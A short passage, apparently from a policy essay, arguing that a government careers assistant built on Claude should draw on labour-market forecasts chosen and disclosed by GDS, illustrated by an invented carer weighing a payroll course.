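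This question is practical as well as embarrassing for a careers assistant. Helen, the invented carer from Leeds, chose a refresher course in payroll, the kind of routine office work that AI might take over. The assistant might steer her and thousands of people like her away from jobs that turn out to last if it followed Amodei's forecast, or into an occupation that is about to shrink if it looked only at past unemployment figures. GDS should choose the labour market forecasts that the assistant uses and show them to users. Otherwise the assistant's answer would depend on whatever Claude absorbed in training, and neither Helen nor GDS would know where it came from.
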